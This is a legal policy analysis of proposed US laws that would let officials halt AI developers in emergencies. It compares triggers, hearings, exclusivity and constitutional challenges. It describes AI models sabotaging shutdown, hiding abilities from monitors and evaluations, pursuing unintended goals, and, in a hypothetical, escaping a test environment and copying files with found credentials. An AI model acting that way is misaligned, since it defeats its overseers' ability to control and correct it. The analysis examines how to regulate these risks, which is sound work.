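Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict "a frontier developer's development, deployment, or internal use of a frontier model". A frontier developer is any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill also defines "large" and "very large" developers by revenue and spending, but uses those categories for other duties, such as audits. A start-up with no revenue could therefore receive an emergency order if it had begun a big enough training run. Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it,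 so it could not use this power against a dangerous model trained with less compute.

The definition of a frontier model could make it harder for the Secretary to stop a training run. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer halfway through a run could argue that its model had not yet crossed the threshold. The drafters probably meant to cover unfinished runs, since section 8 refers to development and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, but it would be better to settle the point before an emergency.

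The Secretary must find that the work presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

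- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means only that such a risk is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition would cover a model that creates a risk today of a disaster two years away, because it applies to the risk and not to the harm. The pipeline law's imminent-hazard test applies to the harm. A court might read more urgency into "imminent", but the Secretary would start with more discretion than the pipeline regulator has.

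The finding must be in writing and give the facts and main reasons behind it. If Commerce has published methods for assessing the danger, it must apply them to the developer's work and include the results. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new position, but does not need that official's agreement. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to consider how a halt would affect customers or the economy, though PHMSA must consider such effects before it issues a pipeline emergency order.

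### Provisional orders and final orders

The Secretary can act before completing the finding by issuing a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination". Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary can skip these steps by explaining why in writing, but must promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.

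A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, Commerce must hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Under these rules, Anthropic, which complained in June that it had received only verbal evidence, would have received much more information.

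The provisional order also ends seven days after the hearing decision, if that comes before day 45. A developer that applied on the first day could therefore get a decision by day 31 and be free of the order by day 38, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, after completing a written finding, and after the developer has either let its ten days pass or received a hearing decision. The Secretary has a strong reason to meet the 30-day deadline, because the halt ends if the provisional order reaches day 45 without a hearing decision. The Secretary can't then issue another provisional order against the same work unless the facts have materially changed.

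A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts each time. There is no limit on the number of renewals, so a halt could last for years if the danger did.

The Secretary can limit an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or apply it only while a particular safeguard is missing. The order must state what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. A developer can apply for release at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The Secretary must lift the order to the extent that the work would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. FRA chose to list conditions for ending its orders for Blackwell Northern and SEPTA, but section 8 would require the Secretary to list them.

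A developer that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

In the first weeks, until a final order follows, the bill lets a developer challenge a provisional order in court only by arguing that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Suing does not pause the order.

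### Why each developer needs its own order

Section 8 would create single-operator orders. An order must "identify the frontier developer subject to the order and the frontier model or models" it covers, so it can cover several models but only one developer. The finding concerns that developer's work, the developer takes the corrective action, and the deadline for requesting a hearing runs from the day the developer receives the order.

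The government could try to get around this by citing the Dictionary Act, under which singular words in federal statutes include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise, but the context here strongly indicates otherwise. Even if a court accepted a single document naming five companies, Commerce would still need a finding about each company's model. It could not order everyone above 10^26 operations to stop, because that threshold determines only who is eligible for an order.

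The Secretary could issue five separate orders on the same day. This would be much easier than bringing thirty cases over a defective brand of pipe, because so few companies train models at this scale. If all five companies used a training technique that taught models to hide dangerous abilities, the orders could share much of their reasoning. The hard part would be getting evidence about models at companies that had not reported a problem.

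The bill would require independent verification organisations, private assessors with a federal licence, to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. But this duty would apply only to their assessments of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A smaller developer using the same technique could go unnoticed.

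The Secretary must notify Congress of every order within three days but has to publish only final orders, their renewals and any decision to end an order. Another company could therefore keep using a technique for up to 45 days without knowing that Commerce had found it dangerous at a rival.

An order would still extend somewhat beyond the named company, binding the developer's affiliates and successors and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the prohibited work. That could include a cloud provider that keeps running the model for the developer. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified copies of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Without these provisions, a developer could fine-tune a halted model slightly and release it under another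 name.

The order is harder to apply to an unrelated company that later trained its own model on the halted model's outputs. Read literally, the order would cover the new model but would not bind the company unless it was working with the halted developer. The Secretary would probably have to serve the company with a separate order.

### The exclusivity clause

Subsection (l) would also make section 8 "the exclusive means" for any federal department or official, "including the President", to suspend, restrict or place conditions on a frontier developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would apply even if that risk were only a substantial part of the reason. No other law could authorise such a measure unless it expressly referred to section 8. An unauthorised measure would be unenforceable, and a developer facing one could ask the federal trial court in Washington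 to block it.

The events of June 2026 illustrate the case for this clause. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the export controls on Anthropic showed that the federal government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. A new emergency procedure with hearings and deadlines would give a developer little protection if officials could instead use an older law that had neither.

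But because section 8 applies to only one developer at a time, the clause would also prevent an industry-wide halt on this ground. If the government learned that every large training run was about to become dangerous for the same reason, the Secretary could not bind the whole industry under section 8. Nor could the President do so under emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, or an agency with a good-cause rule. A President might still claim a constitutional power, which a statute can't abolish, but would be acting against an express instruction from Congress.

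The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce issue orders against individual developers, as PHMSA could against individual operators before 2016, but would bar the rest of the federal government from taking broader action. Congress could avoid this by letting section 8 orders cover every developer with a specified feature, with separate relief for companies that lack it. The exclusivity clause would still protect developers from improvised measures.

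The clause covers only one reason for acting. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy a model it did not trust, and Commerce could still use export law because of a lesser danger or a foreign policy concern. If a case like Anthropic's went to court, the government would have an incentive to play down the danger, because a modest risk would leave it free to use export law. The developer would argue that officials really feared a catastrophe and therefore owed it a hearing under section 8.

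The exclusivity clause also doesn't bind the states. A separate section would pre-empt new state obligations on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, but it does not list emergency shutdowns. Under the July text, a state might therefore lose the power to require independent safety tests but keep the power to shut a model down. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown conflicted with the federal scheme. The November update would treat federal requirements as a floor for state AI laws, according to Bureau of AI. That could leave states freer to require tests.

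### The Homeland Security order in the AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Every covered company would have this duty, but the order to use the switch would go only to a company involved in an incident.

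The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud-computing prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, so coverage could change considerably.

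These thresholds would miss some developers that the FRONTIER Act would reach, such as a well-funded laboratory that trained a very powerful model but didn't sell access to any model. The bill could also cover a software company that had never trained a model but earned enough from a service built on someone else's.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

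- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

This trigger comes later than the FRONTIER Act's, because the Secretary must wait for an incident and cannot act on a forecast alone. The threshold is also lower, since the incident need not be a disaster. Read literally, the fourth category could include a coding assistant that ignored its instructions and pursued a trivial goal of its own. The main safeguard is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would make a shutdown hard to justify in that case.

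These events do not count if they happen during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, or other structured testing. This exemption is sensible because a developer might avoid difficult tests if a bad result could shut down its product. But it also excludes some of the earliest warnings, which come from tests. A model that hid its abilities throughout a safety evaluation would not trigger the emergency power, although the Commerce Secretary could use the evaluation as evidence under the FRONTIER Act.

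Escapes from tests are harder to classify. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The better reading is that the exemption ends when the model gets out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But a developer might argue that the incident was part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so the drafters should settle the point.

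An order could require the company to stop running the model, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Stopping training is not among the listed measures, but the list is not exhaustive. The Secretary might still order a company to stop training a closely related model, but would have to explain how this was a proportionate response to an incident that had already occurred. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users about the order as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check that it has, for example by auditing the company or inspecting its premises.

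The order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails and the order continues. Under the FRONTIER Act and the pipeline law, a missed deadline can instead end the order. The company also has 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing on the penalty.

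One order could perhaps name several companies, but only if they were involved in the same incident, because the Secretary may give orders to "the covered entity at issue". If a model caused harm while running on services operated by two large companies, both could be at issue, and the Dictionary Act would support naming them together. A rival whose model had the same weakness but no part in the incident would not be at issue until it had an incident of its own.

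### Two November proposals still without bill text

On 19 November, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a "targeted" emergency power to halt models that present "a serious and immediate danger". Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text.

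The word "targeted" suggests orders about particular models. "Serious and immediate danger" could be a stricter trigger than the FRONTIER Act's, because it seems to require that the danger itself be close, but that will depend on how the sponsors define the phrase. They also describe their Act as a floor, which would let states adopt stronger protections.

California had released its own recommendations a day earlier. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new AI safety rules in September, reviving the idea of a kill switch that he had vetoed in 2024. According to Newsroom America, the recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.

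The emergency power again seems aimed at individual models. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) describes it as authority for "emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models". It quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praising the report's detailed guidance on the subject. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

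Another recommendation, which comes closer to an industry-wide halt, would let California cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Bullock called this a ban, while the governor's office described a power to impose limits. The difference matters to a company that already uses AI in its research. Either version could apply to every developer within the state's reach that uses the practice, much as FRA's switch order covered every railroad with the same kind of switch. The state could set the limit in advance, after hearing from the companies, rather than as an emergency measure.

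### A ban enacted by Congress

In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced AI development. In an October 2026 Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier cite the bill as a sign of lawmakers' concern about catastrophic outcomes. They also cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause.

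Such a ban would not require a finding that any company's model was dangerous or an official's declaration of an emergency, because Congress would make that judgement itself for all developers. Under *Bi-Metallic*, developers would have no constitutional right to individual hearings, and notice and comment does not apply to Congress.

Halting AI by statute would be slow, because both chambers have to pass the bill and the President has to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. That might work for a danger that lawmakers already believe in, but not for one that a laboratory has just discovered. A statutory pause would also be harder to adjust than an agency's order if new evidence showed that it was too broad or too narrow.

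If Congress had already passed the FRONTIER Act, the drafters of a later ban would be wise to refer expressly to section 8. Congress would be free to change the earlier law, but without that reference, a developer could use the exclusivity clause to argue that an agency had no authority under the ban to stop a training run because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### How wide the power should be

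Jacobs defends the SAFE AI Act by saying that "No industry gets to police itself". That argument supports federal oversight of all the leading developers, but it does not require one order that stops them all. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act also combine general duties with individual orders. Individual orders leave customers with other suppliers if an order turns out to be a mistake.

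The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations put more weight on general rules in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards for advanced AI and require independent audits. They did not ask for an industry-wide halt, but standards and audits that covered every developer would make one easier to justify, because the government would have comparable evidence from several companies. Without that evidence, officials are likely to know most about whichever company has just had an incident.

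Singling out that company can also be unfair if rivals that use the same methods keep working and get ahead. A developer that expected this might test less thoroughly or delay reporting what it found. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act reduce that incentive with reporting duties and penalties, but the companies that keep working would still have a commercial advantage.

Critics have focused more on whether the government should have such a power at all. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece about the Lieu and Moran bill, states the objection in its title. A reliable shutdown mechanism would be an attractive target, and an attacker who gained control of it could cut off hospitals or power companies that depended on the model. The bill would require Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure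 when it writes the rules on shutdown capability, but it does not expressly repeat that requirement for emergency orders.

Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The objection is fair to the SAFE AI Act outline but less fair to the FRONTIER Act, which names the official, requires the order to identify the model and describes the harms in some detail. The FRONTIER Act is weakest on when an order is justified, because a "present or impending" risk need not involve an approaching disaster. The AI Kill Switch Act is clear about who gives the order, but its fourth kind of incident is too broad to give developers much guidance.

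Bureau of AI makes a similar complaint about the two November proposals, whose triggers depend on judgement rather than measurements. Railroad law is no more precise, but FRA had decades of accident reports and inspections to rely on when it judged whether a danger extended beyond one railroad. An AI regulator with an equally open standard would have a much shorter record, and would need that record more for a broad halt than for a narrow one.

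The table compares whom each proposal could stop.

| Proposal | Trigger | Addressee | Duration | Industry-wide order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | One developer, its affiliates and knowing participants | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No, only separate orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | The company, or perhaps companies, involved | No expiry date | No |
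| SAFE AI Act outline | Serious and immediate danger | Apparently developers of particular models | Awaits bill text | Unlikely if the power is "targeted" |
| California recommendations | An emergency | Apparently developers of particular models | Awaits legislation | Unclear, but a cap on self-improvement could cover all developers |
| Sanders and Casar bill | None, because Congress decides | All developers doing the prohibited work | A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | No order needed, since the statute binds everyone |

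## Halting one AI developer: how it would fare in court

Suppose Congress has passed a standby statute, which an agency can use only in an emergency, modelled on section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Developer A is halfway through a training run. In an internal test, the unfinished model escapes its test environment and uses credentials it found there to copy files to an outside server before A's staff cut the connection. Nobody is hurt. A's logs record the whole episode, and A reports it that evening. Two days later, the Secretary of Commerce orders A to stop the run, without giving it notice. Developers B and C continue training models of similar size with similar methods, and neither has reported an escape.

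Section 8 may not cover unfinished models, so we assume here that the new statute does. A could still object that it had no hearing, that the Secretary singled it out, and that the order restricts its speech. It would probably lose on most of these objections if the incident is well documented, because the incident distinguishes A from B and C. A court would be more likely to set aside the order if the Secretary had really acted because of something all three developers have in common.

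### The evidence and the hearing

Under *Hodel*, the government can stop a business before giving it a hearing if the danger is urgent enough. Section 8 requires the Secretary to explain in writing why there was no time for notice. After a two-day wait, that explanation would need to be convincing, since A's engineers could have answered questions within hours.

The later hearing must also be genuine. The leading case on what a company must be told is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). Ralls had bought several companies developing wind farms. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, issued temporary orders that stopped construction and restricted Ralls's access to the sites, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). The President then prohibited the purchase and ordered Ralls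 to sell.

The court held that the government had denied Ralls due process. According to a law firm's summary, Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the government must at least tell the company what it is going to do, show it the evidence, and let it rebut that evidence. Ralls had submitted material to CFIUS and met officials, but without knowing what worried them. The government could withhold classified evidence for security reasons, as Ropes & Gray (2014) explains, but it should have disclosed the rest.

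Ralls faced a permanent order, so the case does not show that A must get all of this before an emergency halt. A would need it soon afterwards, and section 8 would provide it at the hearing. The Secretary must hand over "all information" behind the order, with no stated exception for classified material. The bill allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex in reports to Congress, so a court might conclude that the drafters left the exception out of the hearing rules on purpose. The missing exception matters little in A's case because the main evidence is A's own logs.

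The logs would prove that the model escaped, but the Secretary must also find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a model that copied some files came nowhere near causing a catastrophe. A good record would describe what else the model could have done with the same access, whether it could escape again, and why a smaller measure, such as disconnecting the training cluster from the internet, would not be enough. If the record lacked this, A could win without disputing anything in the logs.

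Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon shows how an agency's past assessments can count against it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the federal trial court in California recorded that a Pentagon agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The department had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026, the day it completed its memo. If Commerce had approved A's security a month before the escape, A would cite that approval. Commerce could answer that the escape had changed its assessment, whereas the Pentagon had no comparable event to cite.

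Some of section 8's hearing rules are open to challenge. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so A would be asking the department to overrule itself, whereas an airline that loses its certificate can appeal to the NTSB. The Secretary also needs only "adequate evidence". The bill's definitions do not explain the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. PHMSA, by contrast, has to show that a pipeline emergency order is more likely than not to be valid. A lower standard is tolerable for a halt of a few weeks, while the facts are still emerging, but A should not lose months of work under that standard.

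The limits on going to court are a bigger problem. A judge can ordinarily review a provisional order only after the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days and issued nothing further, A might never get a ruling on whether the evidence had justified it. The bill preserves claims that section 8 is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly preserve a claim that the Secretary applied a valid law unconstitutionally. A could probably bring that claim anyway. Lawfare notes, in discussing Anthropic's case, that under *Webster v. Doe* (1988) constitutional claims survive even broad limits on court review unless Congress clearly meant to exclude them.

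If A sues over a final order, the trial court must set a schedule within ten days and handle the case as fast as possible. Courts normally grant temporary relief to someone who is likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime, but the bill appears to let the judge suspend the order only after determining that it is unlawful. A might therefore have to win its whole case before it could resume training.

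If the danger allows, the Secretary would be safer giving A time to respond first. The Department of Homeland Security did this in September 2017, when it told federal agencies to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky Lab. According to Judge Tatel's 2018 opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, agencies had 90 days to begin removing the software, and Kaspersky had about two months to respond before the department made a final decision. The Secretary could similarly order A to disconnect the model immediately and give it a week to argue against stopping the run.

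### Whether A can complain that B and C kept going

The Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws, and the courts hold the federal government to the same standard as the states. Most equal protection claims concern groups, but a single person can bring one as a "class of one". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land for access before it would connect Grace Olech and her husband to the water supply, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. The Court let her sue, but she had to show that the village had intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar situation and had no rational basis for doing so.

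Three of the couple's neighbours had faced the same demand, and the justices said the size of the class made no difference. So if the Secretary halted A and B but not C, A and B could bring the same claim.

A would have difficulty showing that B and C were in a similar situation. The owner of a car-repair shop in La Crosse, Wisconsin, lost on this point after the city cited him under its junk-dealer ordinance. He named several other repair shops that had not been cited, but he had no evidence that they had broken the ordinance, according to Iowa State University Extension's *LaCrosse, WI resident fails to establish “class of one” Equal Protection claim*. If neither B's nor C's model has escaped, training a large model by similar methods does not put them in A's position.

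Even if A got past that, it would have to rule out every conceivable rational reason for treating it differently. An appeals court called this "a heavy lift" in a property partnership's suit against a village, in an opinion published by FindLaw. The escape would give the Secretary an obvious reason.

The claim is stronger if B's model had also escaped and the Secretary knew. But in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a police officer on a road where most drivers are speeding. The officer can't stop everyone, and choosing whom to stop is part of the job, so a driver who gets the only ticket has no equal-protection claim merely because the others got none. Olech's case was different because the village had a clear standard, 15 feet, and departed from it.

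In *Engquist*, a state employee claimed she had lost her job out of malice, and the Court decided only that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims. Roberts distinguished a government managing its own staff from one regulating the public. Stopping A's training is regulation, so A could at least bring the claim. But finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" requires a good deal of judgement, which makes the Secretary look more like the traffic officer than the village.

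This forces a tradeoff in drafting the statute. If the statute required the Secretary to halt every run in which a model escaped, A could easily prove that B had been treated better after the same event. A vaguer standard would protect the order from that claim, but would also make it easier for officials to choose a target for bad reasons. The clear standard is still better, because an honest agency can comply by treating B the same way, and A would know in advance what would get its run stopped.

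Bad motives on the government's part could also help A. Olech alleged that the village was punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. The majority did not need that allegation, but Justice Stephen Breyer relied on it because he worried that mistaken zoning decisions would otherwise become constitutional cases. A judge who shared that worry would want A to produce evidence of spite as well as unequal treatment.

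### Explaining the choice of A

A would do better to argue that the order was arbitrary, which is a ground for setting aside a final order under section 8, and agency decisions generally. On a class-of-one claim, a judge will accept any rational reason, even one a lawyer thought of later, but an agency accused of acting arbitrarily has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. If A had compared itself with B and C at its hearing and the Secretary's order did not mention them, the government could not easily add an explanation in court.

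Agencies have wide latitude over whom to pursue first. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), two companies wanted to postpone orders against illegal price discrimination until the commission had issued similar orders against their competitors. One of them, C. E. Niehoff & Co., said it would otherwise go out of business. The Court held that the commission could decide the timing, and that judges should interfere only if there was "a patent abuse of discretion".

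Nine years later, a maker of plumbing fixtures made the same argument with more evidence. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp.* (1967), the commission had ordered the company to stop giving truckload discounts of about 10 percent that hurt smaller customers. Universal-Rundle produced documents suggesting that its main competitors gave discounts of about 18 percent. The company had 5.75 percent of the market, not counting its sales to Sears, and had lost money three years running, while its five largest competitors were profitable. An appeals court told the commission to investigate the whole industry before enforcing the order.

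The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Universal-Rundle had not shown its competitors' discounts were illegal, because a truckload discount broke the law only if it hurt competition between customers. Even if every competitor had been breaking the law, the commission would not necessarily have had to wait. But he added that the commission could not "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry".

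These cases help the Secretary less than they first appear to. Moog and Universal-Rundle both had full proceedings before the commission issued its orders, and Universal-Rundle could still sell plumbing fixtures. But A would have to stop its main project before any hearing, perhaps without having broken any law. A judge could reasonably ask the Secretary for a better explanation than the commission had to give.

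A would also need to raise the comparison in time, so it should ask at its hearing why B and C are still training. In *Moog*, the Court refused to let a company make the argument for the first time on appeal, and Universal-Rundle had said nothing about its competitors during the four years its case was pending.

A may have little evidence to offer about its competitors. Universal-Rundle could find out what its competitors charged, but A can't see how B trains its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors' reports on the largest developers would go to Commerce and be exempt from public-records requests. At the hearing, A would receive the information on which the Secretary relied, which would include nothing about B and C if the Secretary never looked at them. A judge therefore has good reason to expect the Secretary to address whether A's competitors are just as dangerous, without waiting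 for A to prove it.

The explanation can be short. The Secretary could write that A's model had escaped, that Commerce knew of no similar event at B or C, and that it had asked both companies to provide their security logs by a certain date. Regulators may address a problem in steps, starting with the most urgent part. The request for logs would show that the Secretary meant to take the next step.

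In Anthropic's case, the government had no such distinction. By the time of the California ruling, it had conceded that the company's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. The government doesn't have to buy from a company it distrusts, but the Secretary would need a more concrete reason to stop that company from working.

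### If Congress named A itself

The Constitution forbids Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. In Britain, such acts sentenced named people to death. American courts have extended the ban to laws that impose lesser punishments, such as barring former Confederate sympathisers from certain professions after the Civil War.

A could not use the bill of attainder argument against the Secretary's order. The ban on such bills applies to punishment by a legislature, and the standby statute does not name anyone. Congress has described a danger in general terms and left an official to find out whether A's work presents it. That process involves evidence, a hearing and eventually a court, all of which a bill of attainder skips.

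If Congress passed a law stopping A by name, A could argue that the law was a bill of attainder. Kaspersky made that argument after Congress banned federal use of its products in December 2017, and lost. As Tatel explains, a law is a bill of attainder only if it both singles someone out and punishes them. The government admitted that the ban singled out Kaspersky, so the case depended on whether the ban was a punishment.

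To decide whether a law is a punishment, courts ask whether it resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether the record shows that Congress wanted to punish. The second test usually matters most. Experts had warned Congress that Russia could use Kaspersky's software to get into federal computers, with or without the company's help. Removing the software was an ordinary response to that risk. Kaspersky complained that other technology companies also operated in Russia, but the experts had warned about Kaspersky.

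Tatel relied on *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, a 1977 case about a law that put former President Richard Nixon's papers and tapes in government custody. The Supreme Court had called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because only his materials needed immediate attention. In both cases, Congress had also ordered a broader study of the underlying problem, which made it look less like Congress was acting on a grudge. A law that stopped A's run would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it also required an investigation of B and C.

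A law against A would still be harder to defend than the one against Kaspersky. Congress only stopped the government from using Kaspersky's products, and everyone else could keep buying them. Tatel described this as a customer taking its business elsewhere. A law barring A from training models would keep it out of its own line of work, which is closer to the old bans on professions. But the D.C. Circuit has upheld laws that kept named telephone companies out of certain businesses, and it has doubted that corporations suffer from public disgrace as people do. Congress could reduce the legal risk by setting an end date and letting A resume training once it had fixed the problem.

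If Congress did act, A might also lose its chance to challenge the Secretary. Kaspersky had sued over the Homeland Security directive as well, but the new law covered everything in the directive and more. Overturning the directive would not have helped the company, so the court dismissed that case without deciding whether the department had acted lawfully.

### Is a training run speech?

A might argue that it trains a model to speak through it, so stopping the run would silence both A and the model. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether the First Amendment protects training. A's best recent support comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a June 2025 copyright case about training on authors' books. Judge William Alsup compared training to human reading and learning, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) reports, and called the use of the books "transformative—spectacularly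 so".

This helps A only a little. Alsup was deciding a fair-use question, whether Anthropic had used the books for a different purpose from their authors'. He did not have to decide whether a company has a free-speech right to run the computation. Even a finished model's output may not count as speech, and training is further removed from anything a user reads. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at that stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech.

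A would probably lose even if the First Amendment protected training. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and whether it burdened substantially more speech than necessary. The law met this test because Congress was worried about China collecting data on 170 million American users, whatever those users posted. The Secretary's concern that a model might escape is likewise unrelated to what the model says.

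The justices described their TikTok decision as narrow and thought the platform's size and foreign ownership justified treating it differently from others. A is an American company, so the Secretary would have to rely on the escape to justify treating it differently from other developers. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) may fit better. New York wanted to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution, and the Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem because the state was acting against the prostitution, not the books.

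The answer could depend on the danger. The FRONTIER Act also covers the risk that a model will help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. An order based on that risk looks more like a restriction on speech, because the harm comes from information in the model's answers. The bill reduces the problem by excluding information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. Stopping only the dangerous run, and leaving A free to publish its research and sell its older models, would also help.

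A would have a much better case if officials had attacked its politics when they announced the halt. That was how the government lost to Anthropic in California. The Secretary could still lose even with evidence of a real escape, because the government would have to show that it would have stopped the run regardless of A's politics.

### The cost of stopping only one developer

An order against A alone requires the least evidence. The Secretary has A's logs and A's report, and does not have to prove anything about models at companies that have had no known incident. Such an order also does the least damage if the Secretary is wrong, because customers can switch to B and C, and two of the three runs continue.

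On the same facts, the order would put A at a competitive disadvantage. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, and B and C could finish their models in that time. Universal-Rundle made this argument about plumbing fixtures, predicting that its customers would leave for companies that could still offer the discount. The Supreme Court dismissed the prediction as speculation by one of the company's executives. A would need stronger evidence, such as contracts or customer decisions.

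A's loss also depends on how the Secretary writes the order. A could move its chips to a model developed independently of the halted one, unless the order also named that model. A would then lose time on its most important project but would not have to leave its computers idle.

Some of A's researchers may leave for B or C rather than wait for the halt to end. The order would not ordinarily bind them there, because it covers only people who knowingly work with A on the prohibited activity. If the escape resulted from a badly configured server, their departure would mostly be a problem for A. But if a training method caused it, the halt could help spread that method to companies that had not used it.

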